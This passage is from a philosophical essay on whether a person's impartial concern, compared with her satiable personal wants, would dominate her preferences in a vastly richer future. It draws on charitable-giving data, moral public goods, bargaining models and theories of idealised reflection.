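Dziewulski and Woźny also define when a parent counts as an altruist. Her core preferences are the ones she follows when the descendant is indifferent. She is an altruist if she is more altruistic than someone who always follows those core preferences. They prove that this is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle, which here means that she chooses whichever option is better according to both her core preferences and the descendant's preferences, when the two agree.

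This is very easy to satisfy. Even a complete egoist satisfies it, because the definition counts everyone as at least as altruistic as herself. Someone with *k* at one millionth does too, even if she has never given anything away. It fits the weak preference in the argument from abundance quite well, since that argument requires only that she prefer more good to less when she gives up nothing for it.

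The measure also leaves many people unranked. Two egoists with different tastes can't be compared, because one descendant would prefer the first egoist's choices and another would prefer the second's. And by this measure, nobody is more altruistic than a parent who adopts her descendant's preferences, even though she might spend everything on one child and have no impartial concern. The measure captures how far someone gives way to a particular person, which is only part of what we want to know.

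### What people give now

The very rich don't seem to give away a much larger share of their income than other people do, as we would expect if impartial concern guided more of people's spending as they got richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse report very little correlation between wealth and the share of it that people give to charity, and say that within rich countries the correlation might even be negative. They put the wealth of the world's billionaires at about \$16 trillion. If that earns 5% a year after inflation, their yearly income from it is \$800 billion, of which they give away around \$50 billion, or roughly 6%.

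MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the \$50 billion from the giving of everyone with more than \$30 million, who together gave about \$190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they are assigned about a quarter of its giving. This assumes that billionaires give away the same fraction of their wealth as people with \$30 million, so the estimate can't be used to show whether giving rises between those levels. As a partial check, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the fifty biggest American donors gave around \$16 billion in 2024, and that a third of all billionaires live in the United States. Tripling the American figure gives \$48 billion, though some of those donors were not billionaires and the list leaves out smaller gifts.

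The 6% is also a share of income, and billionaires probably reinvest most of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that giving may be 20–50% of what they actually spend. If so, the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires spend between \$50 billion and \$200 billion a year on themselves, or about \$17–67 million each. In the two-part model, with units of \$20,000 a year, someone who stops increasing their own spending at that level has a *k* between one ten-millionth and slightly over one millionth. The calculation is crude because it treats all billionaires alike and counts every gift as impartial, including gifts to a donor's old university. But it shows that the same figures could come from people who already spend as much on themselves as they care to. Whether the figures fit the argument from abundance depends on where the reinvested money ends up.

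Since 2010, more than 200 very wealthy people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give more than half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. A signer who gives little now may still plan to leave most of her fortune to charity, so her low giving doesn't show that her promise was false. But the pledge is a moral commitment, not a legal contract, and the money could instead go to her children.

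Barnett (2023) argues in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that if researchers learn to make AI systems do what people want, the main effect will be to make people much richer, and that people will go on spending mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. He points out that only 3.1% of a typical American household's spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity. Those households were many times richer than their ancestors, but he doubts that wealth had made them much more generous.

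A commenter replied that people's selfish desires would be fairly easy to satiate once everyone was much richer. Values that scale with resources would then dominate, though the commenter admitted that this might be a failure of imagination. Barnett answered that it is very unclear whether selfish preferences can be satiated, and that people today don't obviously give a larger share of their income to charity than people did in the past. He called this a complicated debate, and thought the real disagreement was about how closely the future will resemble the past.

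Barnett's history is weak evidence against the commenter. With *k* at one millionth, a family whose income rose from a tenth of a unit to ten units would be a hundred times richer and still give nothing, but we could not infer from this what it would do with ten thousand. The commenter's picture has a problem too, because ordinary households do give something. In the two-part model, a household that keeps three units and gives away a small amount beyond that must have a *k* of about one sixteenth. If its income then doubled, it should give away half. Hardly any household behaves like this. Small gifts that stay a similar fraction of income fit the logarithmic formula much better, because in that formula greater wealth never changes the proportions.

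### Goods that nobody will pay for alone

People might also care more than their low giving suggests, because a donor pays the whole cost of a good that many others value too. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) illustrates this with a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare is logarithmic in income.

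A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself. Giving a peasant a dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to her as keeping it, so she keeps it. A tax on all 1,000 nobles would give the peasants $1,000 for every dollar it took from her. That is worth ten times what it costs her, so she votes for it. Someone who looked only at her donations would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about the peasants at all.

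Christiano writes that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax, but that is the rate at which the tax stops being better for them than no tax. At 90%, a noble's income falls to a tenth and a peasant's rises tenfold, and these changes cancel out under the logarithmic formula. A reader's comment under *Moral public goods* gives a general formula for the highest rate the nobles would support, which also comes to 90% here. A noble's favourite rate is 45%, which leaves the nobles and the peasants with equal total incomes. The argument works just as well with the lower figure.

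The two-part model gives a similar result. Suppose a thousand people each have 100 units and a *k* of one millionth. None of them gives anything, because each wants to keep the first 999 units. But if they could all agree on a rule, every unit that one of them gave up would produce a thousand units of impartial good, which has the same effect on each person's choice as multiplying *k* by a thousand. With the same preferences, they would each vote to keep only about 31 units and give the other 69.

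In the model, a person needs much less concern for others to support the tax than to donate alone. The two thresholds differ by a factor equal to the number of taxpayers, so with a hundred million taxpayers, her concern could vary a hundred-millionfold and she would still support the tax without donating. This answers another commenter's objection that it would be a suspicious coincidence if people were just charitable enough to support the tax but not charitable enough to donate.

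A large number of contributors also causes trouble for the model. If a million people with a *k* of one millionth could agree on a rule, each would vote to give up everything, including food. Christiano describes this difficulty as a choice between two bad descriptions of ordinary people. Either they care about themselves more than ten million times as much as about a stranger, so almost any donation is senseless, or they care about themselves less than 1% as much as about everyone else together, so they would gladly give up their whole future to make everyone else's life slightly better. He thinks neither fits people who care a lot about themselves and still donate a little. On his account, they give to help end poverty for the same reason they chip in for a local park, which is to contribute to a shared project, even though their own few dollars change hardly anything.

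### Copies of oneself or a good that everyone values

Coordination could matter even to people with linear wants for themselves. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each values her own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good and cares almost nothing about anyone else's copies. If each decides alone, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable to her, so she is a thousand times better off by her own standard.

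A second example adds a satiable want. Ten billion people share \$100 trillion, and each values the outcome at

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*,

where *x* is her spending on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is her spending on copies of herself, and *g* is everyone's spending on the shared good.

| | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | \$400 | nearly \$100 trillion | \$0 |
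| Equal shares, no coordination | \$4 trillion | \$96 trillion | \$0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | \$1 trillion | \$0 | \$99 trillion |

Someone choosing alone spends \$400 on basics, because at that point another dollar adds 0.025 whether she spends it on basics or on copies. Under a shared rule, everyone else contributes a dollar to the shared good for each dollar she does, so her dollar adds 0.05 to her total. Copies add less, so she stops making them and cuts her basics to \$100. She values copies five billion times as much as the shared good, so she would still make copies if the rule covered only four billion people.

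Agreeing on such a rule is the hard part, because each person would like the others to switch while she keeps making copies. Forethought analyses contracts in which each signer pays \$1, but only if at least 90% of the population signs. Suppose each of 100 million people values a dollar of shared spending at 0.001% of a dollar spent on herself. A successful contract would be worth \$900 to each of them, but the calculated chance of success is only 0.001%, because each person hopes that enough others will sign without her. People may therefore give little voluntarily to a shared good even when nearly everyone would be far better off if they all paid for it. This is one reason Forethought favours keeping governments that can tax people for goods they vote for.

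Concentrating wealth can increase giving, as coordination can. In the two-part model, one person with a million units gives away 99.9% of them. If ten thousand people split the same total equally, with 100 units each, they give nothing on their own, because each has her own wants to meet first. Under a shared rule, they give 91%. Forethought finds that a single owner can give more than a coordinated population if people want only a fixed amount for themselves, but gives less if personal wants are logarithmic or square-root. So a much richer world would act more on impartial concern only to the extent that individuals became much richer or learned to act together.

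### Whether coordination reveals hidden concern

If people care much more than their donations suggest, we should expect them to vote for generous redistribution, because a tax makes everyone pay. Governments do redistribute heavily at home, although voters may support this partly because they expect to benefit. Foreign aid is a better test of their concern for others. Few rich countries meet their longstanding target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Christiano expects countries acting separately to give too little, for the same reason that individuals do. He suggests that if everyone in the rich world cared equally about themselves, their country and the whole world, each country might send 10% of its redistribution abroad when acting alone, while everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. But in a large country like the United States, hundreds of millions of taxpayers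 already share the cost of aid, so voters should support generous aid even if their concern for each foreigner is extremely weak. Those who don't may doubt that aid works, or may not care enough.

A reader of *Moral public goods* argued that if donors really wanted a world without extreme poverty, they would try harder to arrange joint action. To this reader, the fact that they mostly give on their own suggests that they want to be good people, or at least to seem so to themselves. This motive is close to Andreoni's warm glow, which is a want about oneself. Giving alone doesn't establish that motive, though, since organising a tax is much harder than writing a cheque, and people who care about poverty also campaign for more aid.

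How people respond to the price of doing good may be a better guide to how they would divide growing wealth than how much they give. A shared rule makes doing good cheaper, because each dollar a person gives up brings in many more from others. But Forethought observes that people who learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar very rarely change how much they give in total. They behave as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for others, whatever it buys. We could model this as a bargain between two parts of a person, one that cares only about her own projects and one that cares only about the shared good, with each part getting a fixed share of the budget. If the selfish part holds 97% today, it would still hold 97% however cheap doing good became and however much her wealth grew, even if she came to own a galaxy.

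## Whether the impartial part alone makes a person hard to satisfy

The share of her wealth that a woman spends on others doesn't measure how much she would lose if the spending did no good. She might give away nine tenths of her fortune because she has run out of good uses for it, and hardly mind if the money never reached anybody. To find out whether impartial concern makes her hard to satisfy, we need to know how much of the value she could attain comes from that concern.

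### Shares of spending and shares of value

The woman from the earlier example values the result at *c*/(*c* + 1) + *kg*, with *k* at one millionth. She keeps the first 999 units of her wealth and gives away the rest. The last column shows how much of her best attainable value she still has if she gets her 999 units but everything else goes to waste.

| Wealth | Share she would spend impartially | Value from her own life | Value from impartial spending | Value left if only her personal wants are met |
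|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.999 | 0.009 | 99% |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 99.9999999% | 0.999 | about 1 million | 0.0001% |

At a wealth of 10,000, she gives away 90% of what she has, but 99% of the value comes from her own life. She is still easy to satisfy, because a future that met only her personal wants would be almost as good as the best she could have. At a wealth of a trillion, the same future would give her only a millionth of the possible value.

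Most of her spending becomes impartial long before most of the value comes from it. She gives away half her wealth when she has 1,998 units, but she needs about a million before impartial spending provides half the value. Weaker impartial concern widens the gap. If *k* were a million times smaller, she would give away half at about two million units, but impartial spending would not provide half the value until she had a trillion.

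Suppose a trillion units are at stake, and she can choose between having her 999 units for certain, with everything else wasted, and a one-in-a-million chance of the best use of the whole trillion, with extinction otherwise. The certain future is worth 0.999 to her and the gamble slightly more than 1, so she would prefer the gamble, although it would almost certainly kill her. Most people would probably refuse it. If she would too, either her *k* is below one millionth or her concern stops being linear before a trillion units.

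A smaller *k* may not make her any easier to satisfy. If a unit is the energy that a person in a rich country uses today, the reachable galaxies could supply nearly 10⁴⁴ units. When she judges a whole future, she should count impartial good no matter whose resources produce it. With *k* at 10⁻⁴⁰, she would keep 10²⁰ units before giving anything away, so her behavior on Earth would look the same as an egoist's. Yet the best use of the galaxies would be worth thousands of times as much to her as everything she could have for herself. Her own life would provide at least half the value only if *k* were about 10⁻⁴⁴ or less. So if impartial concern stays linear across all the reachable galaxies, almost any amount of it makes a person hard to satisfy.

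### Linear concern that is too small to matter

Impartial concern can be nearly linear and still make no practical difference. As we saw, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe leaves an impartial ranking almost linear if aliens already supply most of the value. In a purely impartial ranking, it doesn't matter how little humanity can add, because the gamble test measures everything relative to that amount. But a person who also has personal wants will compare humanity's small addition with her own life.

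Suppose her impartial value is *M* times *X*/(*X* + 1,000,000), where *X* is the number of units in good use anywhere in the universe. *M* is the ceiling on her impartial value, just as 1 is the ceiling on her personal value. If aliens already have 10¹⁵ units in good use and humanity could add 10¹², each unit humanity adds is worth about *M* × 10⁻²⁴, and its whole contribution is worth about *M* × 10⁻¹². The curve is almost straight over this range, so the first half of the contribution provides 50.02% of the gain.

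If *M* is 1, a perfect universe matters to her as much as a perfect life of her own. Everything humanity could add is then worth a trillionth of her own life, so she would consider almost any future mostly great if she did well in it. Her impartial concern can provide half the value only if *M* is at least about a trillion.

| | No aliens | Aliens with 10¹⁵ units |
|---|---|---|
| ***M* = 1** | Humanity can add almost 1, and a million units provide half of it | Humanity can add 10⁻¹², and half of it takes half a trillion units |
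| ***M* = 10¹⁵** | Humanity can add almost 10¹⁵, and a million units provide half of it | Humanity can add about 1,000, and half of it takes half a trillion units |

She is hard to satisfy only in the bottom right corner, where aliens make her impartial concern nearly linear and *M* is large enough for that concern to outweigh her personal wants. When *M* is 1, aliens make her impartial concern fussier but also negligible.

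If she believes in the aliens, even an *M* of 10¹⁵ is compatible with ordinary behaviour. A unit is then worth a billionth of her own ideal life, and she would keep about 31,600 units before giving any away. If she came to believe that there were no aliens and *M* stayed the same, a single unit would be worth a billion such lives to her, and she would die to provide a billionth of a unit. Hardly anyone's concern for a nearby child depends so heavily on whether aliens exist, so it would be natural for her to change *M* when she changed her mind about them. We then need to know how she should set it.

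### Two ways to set the weights

She could keep a fixed exchange rate, so that an extra unit of impartial good would be worth the same amount of personal good to her in any universe. The impartial share of the value would then rise with the size of the universe, as it does in the first table.

She could instead decide that impartial good makes up a fixed 30% of the difference between the worst and the best she could get, whatever the universe is like. A future that met only her personal wants would then be worth 0.7, and she would be easygoing in a universe of any size. If she chose 70% for impartial good, the same future would be worth 0.3.

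Fixed shares fit the way many people talk, since someone may say she cares equally about her own life and the world. But fixed shares make her concern for each stranger depend on how much else exists. Suppose she believes a trillion units are at stake, then learns there are a million times more. To keep the impartial share at 30%, she has to value each unit a million times less. Learning about distant galaxies would therefore make her much less willing to help a nearby village.

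Moorhouse and MacAskill raise this objection in discussing how to act when we don't know which moral theory is right. That problem has the same mathematical form, because a unit of value in one theory has no obvious equivalent in another. They suppose someone gives equal credence to three utilitarian views, and they make up values for four futures.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
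|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If she averages the columns, the common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53, so she would give it up for a 54% chance of the best feasible future. This average assumes that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views. But around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone who had weighted the views this way would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, even in choices whose effects she already knew. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this absurd.

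We could also scale the views differently. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper bound both count suffering without limit, so they plausibly assign the worst future the same value. To match them there, we multiply the whole unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views plausibly assign good futures the same values, so we leave their columns alone. The best feasible future then has a total of 10,002 and the common-sense utopia a total of 2.6. She would now give up the utopia for a chance of about one in 3,800 of the best feasible future, although neither her credences nor any view's ranking of gambles has changed.

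Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider variance normalisation, which rescales each view until its values have the same typical spread over a fixed range of possible outcomes. We can apply it to one person's personal wants and impartial concern. If half of all possible futures meet her personal wants completely, with a value of 1, and the rest do not meet them at all, with a value of 0, the standard deviation of her personal value is 0.5. If one future in 10,000 is ideal by her impartial standard, with a value of 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing, the standard deviation of her impartial value is about 0.01. To equalise the two, she has to multiply her impartial values by 50, so an ideal universe is worth fifty times as much to her as an ideal life.

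In this example, variance normalisation gives impartial concern more weight because it is hard to satisfy. The effect is similar for moral theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that the gap between extinction and a eutopia is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. The main argument for the method is that it makes the stakes equally high in general for every view. That may be a fair way to treat rival theories, but it describes a person poorly, because a devoted philanthropist and a near-egoist would get the same weights if their ideal futures were equally rare. The method also escapes the objection from cosmology only if the range of outcomes stays fixed when she gets the news. If she updates the range to include a larger universe, the spread of her impartial values grows and each unit counts for less.

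The choice of method for combining views can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Simple averaging ranks the ambitious option far below extinction. Variance normalisation ranks the cautious option slightly higher than the ambitious one, while the method that matches the views in pairs ranks the ambitious option far higher.

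### What her choices can show about the rate

Unlike a moral theory, a person makes choices, so her exchange rate between her own wants and her impartial concern need not be arbitrary. If she would give up one unit of her own spending for a million units spent on strangers, but not for half a million, we have learned something about the rate. But she has made all her choices at a tiny scale, and nobody has ever had to choose between things as different in size as a house and a galaxy.

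We can't infer from her choices about small amounts what happens to her concern at large ones. Suppose three women each value their first unit of impartial spending at one millionth. The first woman's concern is linear, the second's levels off at 1,000, and the third's levels off at 0.1.

| Impartial concern | Value of the 1,000th unit given, compared with the first | Value of a trillion units | Share of attainable value from her own life |
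|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 99.9998% | 999 | 0.1% |
| Ceiling of 0.1 | 98% | 0.1 | 91% |

At \$20,000 a unit, a thousand units is \$20 million, and no one could reliably distinguish these women by their gifts up to that amount. Yet one of them gets 91% of her attainable value from her own life, while the others get almost none from theirs. A person can also get most of her value from impartial good without needing most of the resources. The woman with a ceiling of 1,000 gets 99.9% of her value from impartial good, but a billion units, a thousandth of the total, provide half of it.

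We can narrow down the rate, *k*, more easily than the shape of her impartial concern. If a woman has 100 units and gives nothing away on her own, her *k* must be less than about 10⁻⁴. Her votes can set a lower limit. If she votes for a levy on a million people like her, each unit she pays brings a million units of impartial good, so her *k* must be at least about 10⁻¹⁰. These limits are a factor of a million apart, but if her concern is linear, a trillion units are worth at least a hundred times as much to her as her own life anywhere in that range. Her votes could therefore settle the question if we knew that her concern was linear, but we can't tell that from her votes.

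She could also imagine larger choices. If she would give up her own long life so that one galaxy could flourish, the galaxy is worth at least 1 to her, and linear concern would make twenty billion galaxies worth at least twenty billion. To test whether her concern is linear, she could ask whether she would also give up her life for a second galaxy if the first were already flourishing, and for a twenty-billionth if all the others were. It is easy to give generous answers to such questions, since she will never have to act on them.

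### A bargain between the parts

Bargaining can divide resources without an exchange rate. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "parliamentary" model of moral uncertainty, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates negotiate. We can imagine a similar negotiation between a person's self-regarding wants and her impartial concern to help us look for a division that is good by both standards.

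The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one bargainer's values by a thousand would multiply every product by a thousand, so the same deal would still have the highest product. So we don't need to know how a unit of personal good compares with a unit of impartial good to choose a deal this way.

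Suppose there are a trillion units and neither part gets anything without a deal. The personal part then gets the number of units *c* that maximizes *c*/(*c* + 1) times (10¹² − *c*), which is just under a million. That is about a millionth of the resources, and each part gets 99.9999% of the most it could have had. Giving the personal part more bargaining power makes little difference. With 97% of the power, so that its gain has an exponent of 0.97 and the other part's gain has an exponent of 0.03, it would get only about 5.7 million units.

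Giving the selfish part a fixed 97% of the budget would be very different. The selfish part would hold 970 billion units and get almost nothing from most of them. It could do better by trading the surplus for something scarce, such as a particular valley on Earth. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar trade between groups. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, total utilitarians settle all the other reachable galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want, even if the total utilitarians are a small minority. The paper compares such trades to the purchases of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls little of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because he wants them more than their owners do.

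But the Nash model describes ordinary people badly. It implies that a woman with 100 units, whose two parts had equal power, would keep nine and give away 91. Even with 97% of the power on the personal side, she would give away 57. The model also can't measure how much she loses when only one part is satisfied, because the Nash product is zero whenever the impartial part gets nothing, no matter how well she lives. Bargaining shows that great wealth could nearly satisfy both kinds of want together, but it leaves open whether she would be content with a future that satisfied only the personal ones.

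### Influence that the impartial part might have traded away

Bargaining could also leave impartial concern with almost no influence, a possibility Wei Dai raised in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). "Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's term for the value lost while reachable resources go unused. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but when Dai wrote, the best guess was only about 10¹²⁰ operations.

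Dai imagines a total utilitarian called Tom and an egoist called Eve. Both think the universe is equally likely to support 10¹²⁰ operations or a number far too large to write out. They make a deal. If the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, \$1 million. If it is large, Eve will give Tom \$100,000. Eve expects to gain \$450,000. Tom accepts because so much more is at stake for him in the large universe that he wants any extra resources he can get there.

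Suppose Tom and Eve are two parts of one person, and the universe turns out to be small. If they had made the deal, the egoistic part would now be in charge. They made no deal, but according to updateless decision theory, which Dai originated, a person should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned which situation she was in. Dai asked whether we should therefore stop caring about waste in our universe. Dai still seemed to care, and left the question open.

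The argument assumes that the exchange rate between impartial good and personal wants is fixed across universes. If impartial good instead made up the same share of the total in every universe, the impartial part would care equally about using small and large universes well, and it would have no reason to trade away its influence in either.

A satiable personal part would also gain only a millionth more from winning the rest of the universe, because the Nash bargain over a trillion units already gives it 99.9999% of what it could get. Dai's deal matters more for money and time today, when both parts want more than they have. It would also matter more if the impartial part's rival could use whole galaxies, as the nationalist could, or wanted to keep them empty.

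*Moral Trade, Impact Distributions and Large Worlds* (Larks, 2024) extends the idea. In its thought experiment, moral theories make a deal before they know whose decisions they will guide. A theory that mainly forbids wrongdoing gives equal weight to everyone's conduct, while one that adds up consequences gives the most weight to the people with the most influence. In Larks's illustration, the least influential 75% of people account for only about 38% of the expected impact. Both theories therefore do better if the first guides that 75% and the second guides the rest than if they share control of everyone equally.

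Larks then applies the same reasoning to worlds of different sizes. A bargain made in ignorance of physics might have given theories that add up consequences full control in infinite worlds and no influence in finite ones. If we find that we can affect only a finite world, we should give these theories less weight. How much less depends on each side's bargaining power and on how likely it seemed beforehand that we could affect an infinite world. For a woman who owned galaxies, the first trade would give her impartial concern more weight because her influence is enormous, but the second would give it less because her world is finite.

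People who dislike these conclusions can reply that nobody is bound by a deal that nobody made. Dai answers that if we rule out trades between a person's moral theories, she may choose an option that is no better than some alternative according to any of her theories, and worse according to some. But the trades give Dai's result only if the person bargains before learning the size of the universe. The promises would also be hard to keep. If the universe had turned out to be large, the personal part would have had to accept great sacrifices, and people who sacrifice too much often stop being useful to anyone. A sensible impartial part would therefore not have given up much in exchange for such a promise.

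Dai granted in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. Dai also suggests there that our actions could matter in much larger universes, for example if a computer in one of them is simulating ours. If so, the impartial part would have had good reason to keep its influence in a universe that seemed small.

*Universes can specialize* (2026) describes trade between universes that can't communicate but might simulate one another to predict who will cooperate. It also lists deals that people might want to have made in advance. One of them gives a person's preferences more power in futures where they can make very good use of a large share of all resources, which would favour linear concern over satiable wants. One reader objects to the whole idea because nobody benefits from goods made in a universe they can't reach. This is a good objection for most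 personal wants, since a house in another universe is no use to anyone here. It has less force against impartial concern, because people in another universe can be happy even if we never meet them.

### Conflicts that a division of resources can't settle

Every bargain so far has relied on the personal part needing only a small share of the resources. But a person's wants can also conflict over risks she can't divide, such as the risk that everyone dies, in which case a millionth of the galaxies would be no use to her.

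Suppose, in the earlier choice between the cautious and ambitious options, that eutopia and the common-sense utopia would each fully meet her personal wants, and that dystopia would be no worse for her than extinction. The cautious option then gives her a 95% chance of getting what she wants for herself, and the ambitious option gives her 70%. On the unbounded view's numbers for her impartial concern, the cautious option is worth about 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. The cautious option is therefore better for her personal wants and the ambitious one is better for her impartial concern, but she can't choose a separate future for each.

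Which option she should prefer depends on the exchange rate between her personal wants and her impartial concern. She should prefer the ambitious option if, impartially, the best feasible future is worth more to her than about 0.45 of an ideal life, and the cautious one if it is worth less. The Nash rule favours the ambitious option, with a product of 0.42 against 0.05, but only because it leaves out how weak her impartial concern might be.

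Her wants could also conflict over how many people exist. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), who oppose new housing near them, with people who might oppose a future with a large population because they would enjoy a less crowded universe more. For example, if too many people strongly want a private planet, a larger population will frustrate some of them.

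A commenter on that post replies that personal wealth need not conflict with impartial concern. The Milky Way alone has enough stars to give everyone now alive a solar system, leaving all the other galaxies free. Rare goods on Earth needn't use up much either. A beach might one day cost as much as a galaxy, but whoever sold the beach could use the galaxy for something else. The commenter thinks aesthetic preferences matter more, such as wanting a clean, untouched universe rather than one "packed with joy".

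How hard it is to satisfy a person who wants an uncrowded universe depends on what she means by "uncrowded". If she wants quiet surroundings, a few empty star systems would be enough, and she would never notice a trillion people in another galaxy. If she wants the universe itself to be empty, every settled galaxy makes things worse for her, wherever it is. That want requires nearly everything to stay unused, even though she uses almost nothing herself. If that want and her wish for happy people everywhere were both linear and had equal bargaining power, the Nash rule would leave half the galaxies empty and fill the other half, so each want would be only half satisfied.

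She may also mistake a personal want for an impartial concern. The "repugnant conclusion" is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. The *Cosmic NIMBYs* post suggests that people who reject this claim tend to imagine themselves in the small, happy population and don't want to lose their place. They might then mistake this personal want for a moral belief in high average welfare, and so think they have an easily satisfied impartial concern.

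Morality may not require a person to do everything her impartial concern favours. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people have an "agent-centred prerogative" to give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some fixed multiple. On this view, a person may choose a worse outcome if the total good lost is no more than that multiple of what she would have sacrificed to bring about the better one.

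Suppose the multiple is a million, her own good follows the curve *c*/(*c* + 1), and each unit she gives away does one unit of good for strangers. She may then keep about 999 units and must give away the rest. The woman with a *k* of one millionth chose the same division because she wanted to give, while someone with this prerogative might want to keep everything and have a duty to give. The prerogative also governs what a person may do without changing the impartial ranking of outcomes, so a woman could be entitled to keep her 999 units and still wish that somebody would fill the galaxies with happy people.

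Scheffler's prerogative protects people from the demands of ordinary charity much better than from cosmic ones. Suppose it let a woman multiply the weight of her own interests by a million. If she accepted that new lives count, she would still have to give up her life to create far more than a million equally good ones. To keep a galaxy for her own use, she would need a multiple of about 10⁶⁷. Shelly Kagan objected in "Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?" (1984) that a prerogative like Scheffler's lets people harm others for their own benefit as well as refuse to help them. A multiple of 10⁶⁷ would let her kill everyone else on Earth to save her own life.

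## Whether reflection increases the impartial share

All of these calculations used a person's current wants. Her idealised preferences might give impartial good a larger or smaller share of the value she could attain.

### What to ask a reflective self

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton described an idealised version of a person, A. This version, A+, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and never makes a mistake about how to get what he wants. Railton would ask A+ what he would want A to want if he had to take A's place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus does, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

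Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Loeb (1995) explains, Brandt counted a desire as rational only if it would survive as much criticism and correction as facts and logic can supply.

Railton was defining what is good for A. If A+ would want A to care about strangers, Railton's definition makes the strangers' welfare part of A's own good, which brings back Overvold's problem of explaining how anyone could sacrifice himself. We can avoid this by using A+ only to find out what a person would want, then sorting those wants by what they are about.

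Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two may need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more, but A may need it badly. Michael Smith made the same choice in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he treated the reflective self as an adviser rather than an example to copy. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, explains the difference with Smith's case of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of the player would shake her opponent's hand. But if the actual player went near her opponent, she would lose control and hit the opponent in the face with her racquet. Her rational self would therefore advise her to leave the court and calm down.

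Whether a person's self-regarding wants look satiable could depend on which question we ask. If we asked what a fully informed version of the woman with the long, rich life would want for herself, the answer might be a mind the size of a planet, so that she could go on using powers far beyond any human's. If we then attributed that want to the actual woman, she would seem to need enormous resources for herself. But if we asked what the fully informed version would want for the woman she used to be, the answer might be good health, friends and a comfortable home, because a human being can't use much more.

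Advice is a worse guide to her impartial concern. Her reflective self might care about little except the galaxies and still advise her not to think about them, because she would lie awake worrying and help nobody. Such advice shows which wants would be useful for her to have. To measure the impartial share, we should ask her reflective self to rank whole futures, knowing that she would live the original woman's life in each.

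### Whether everyone would reach the same answer

If all fully rational people wanted the same things, we could hope to work out the impartial share once for everybody. Smith argued in 1994 that there are reasons for action only if fully rational people would agree in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Sobel replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) that Smith had justified neither claim. Gilbert Harman had already suggested a counterexample, a successful criminal who cares nothing for his victims and seems to make no mistake in reasoning. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to Harman was inadequate.

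In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepts that his argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers who examine each other's premises and find what seem good grounds for rejecting them. One ends up with a utilitarian's desires and the other with a contractualist's, which centre on principles that people could justify to one another. We could not say that one of them started from bad premises without already knowing what ideal reasoners want. Smith once blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he could not define either without assuming the answer.

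Smith now hopes to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent. He expects them to be deontological, meaning roughly that they concern how we may treat one another. Even if he is right, they might forbid someone to rob her neighbour without making her want to fill a galaxy with happy people.

However, disagreement about what is good doesn't necessarily lower the impartial share. Two people who want the galaxies used in completely different ways could both get 99% of their attainable value from impartial good. We need to know whether reflection tends to push people's concern in one direction.

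### Why impartial concern might grow

Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reflection increases the impartial share. Evolution gave our ancestors concern for their relatives and for those who returned their favours. But people who live in groups have to defend their conduct to each other, and "it benefits me" convinces nobody else, so they need reasons that apply to everyone in the group. Once they reason in this way, they can ask why only their village should count, and then why only their country or species should. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because people who start cannot see where it will take them.

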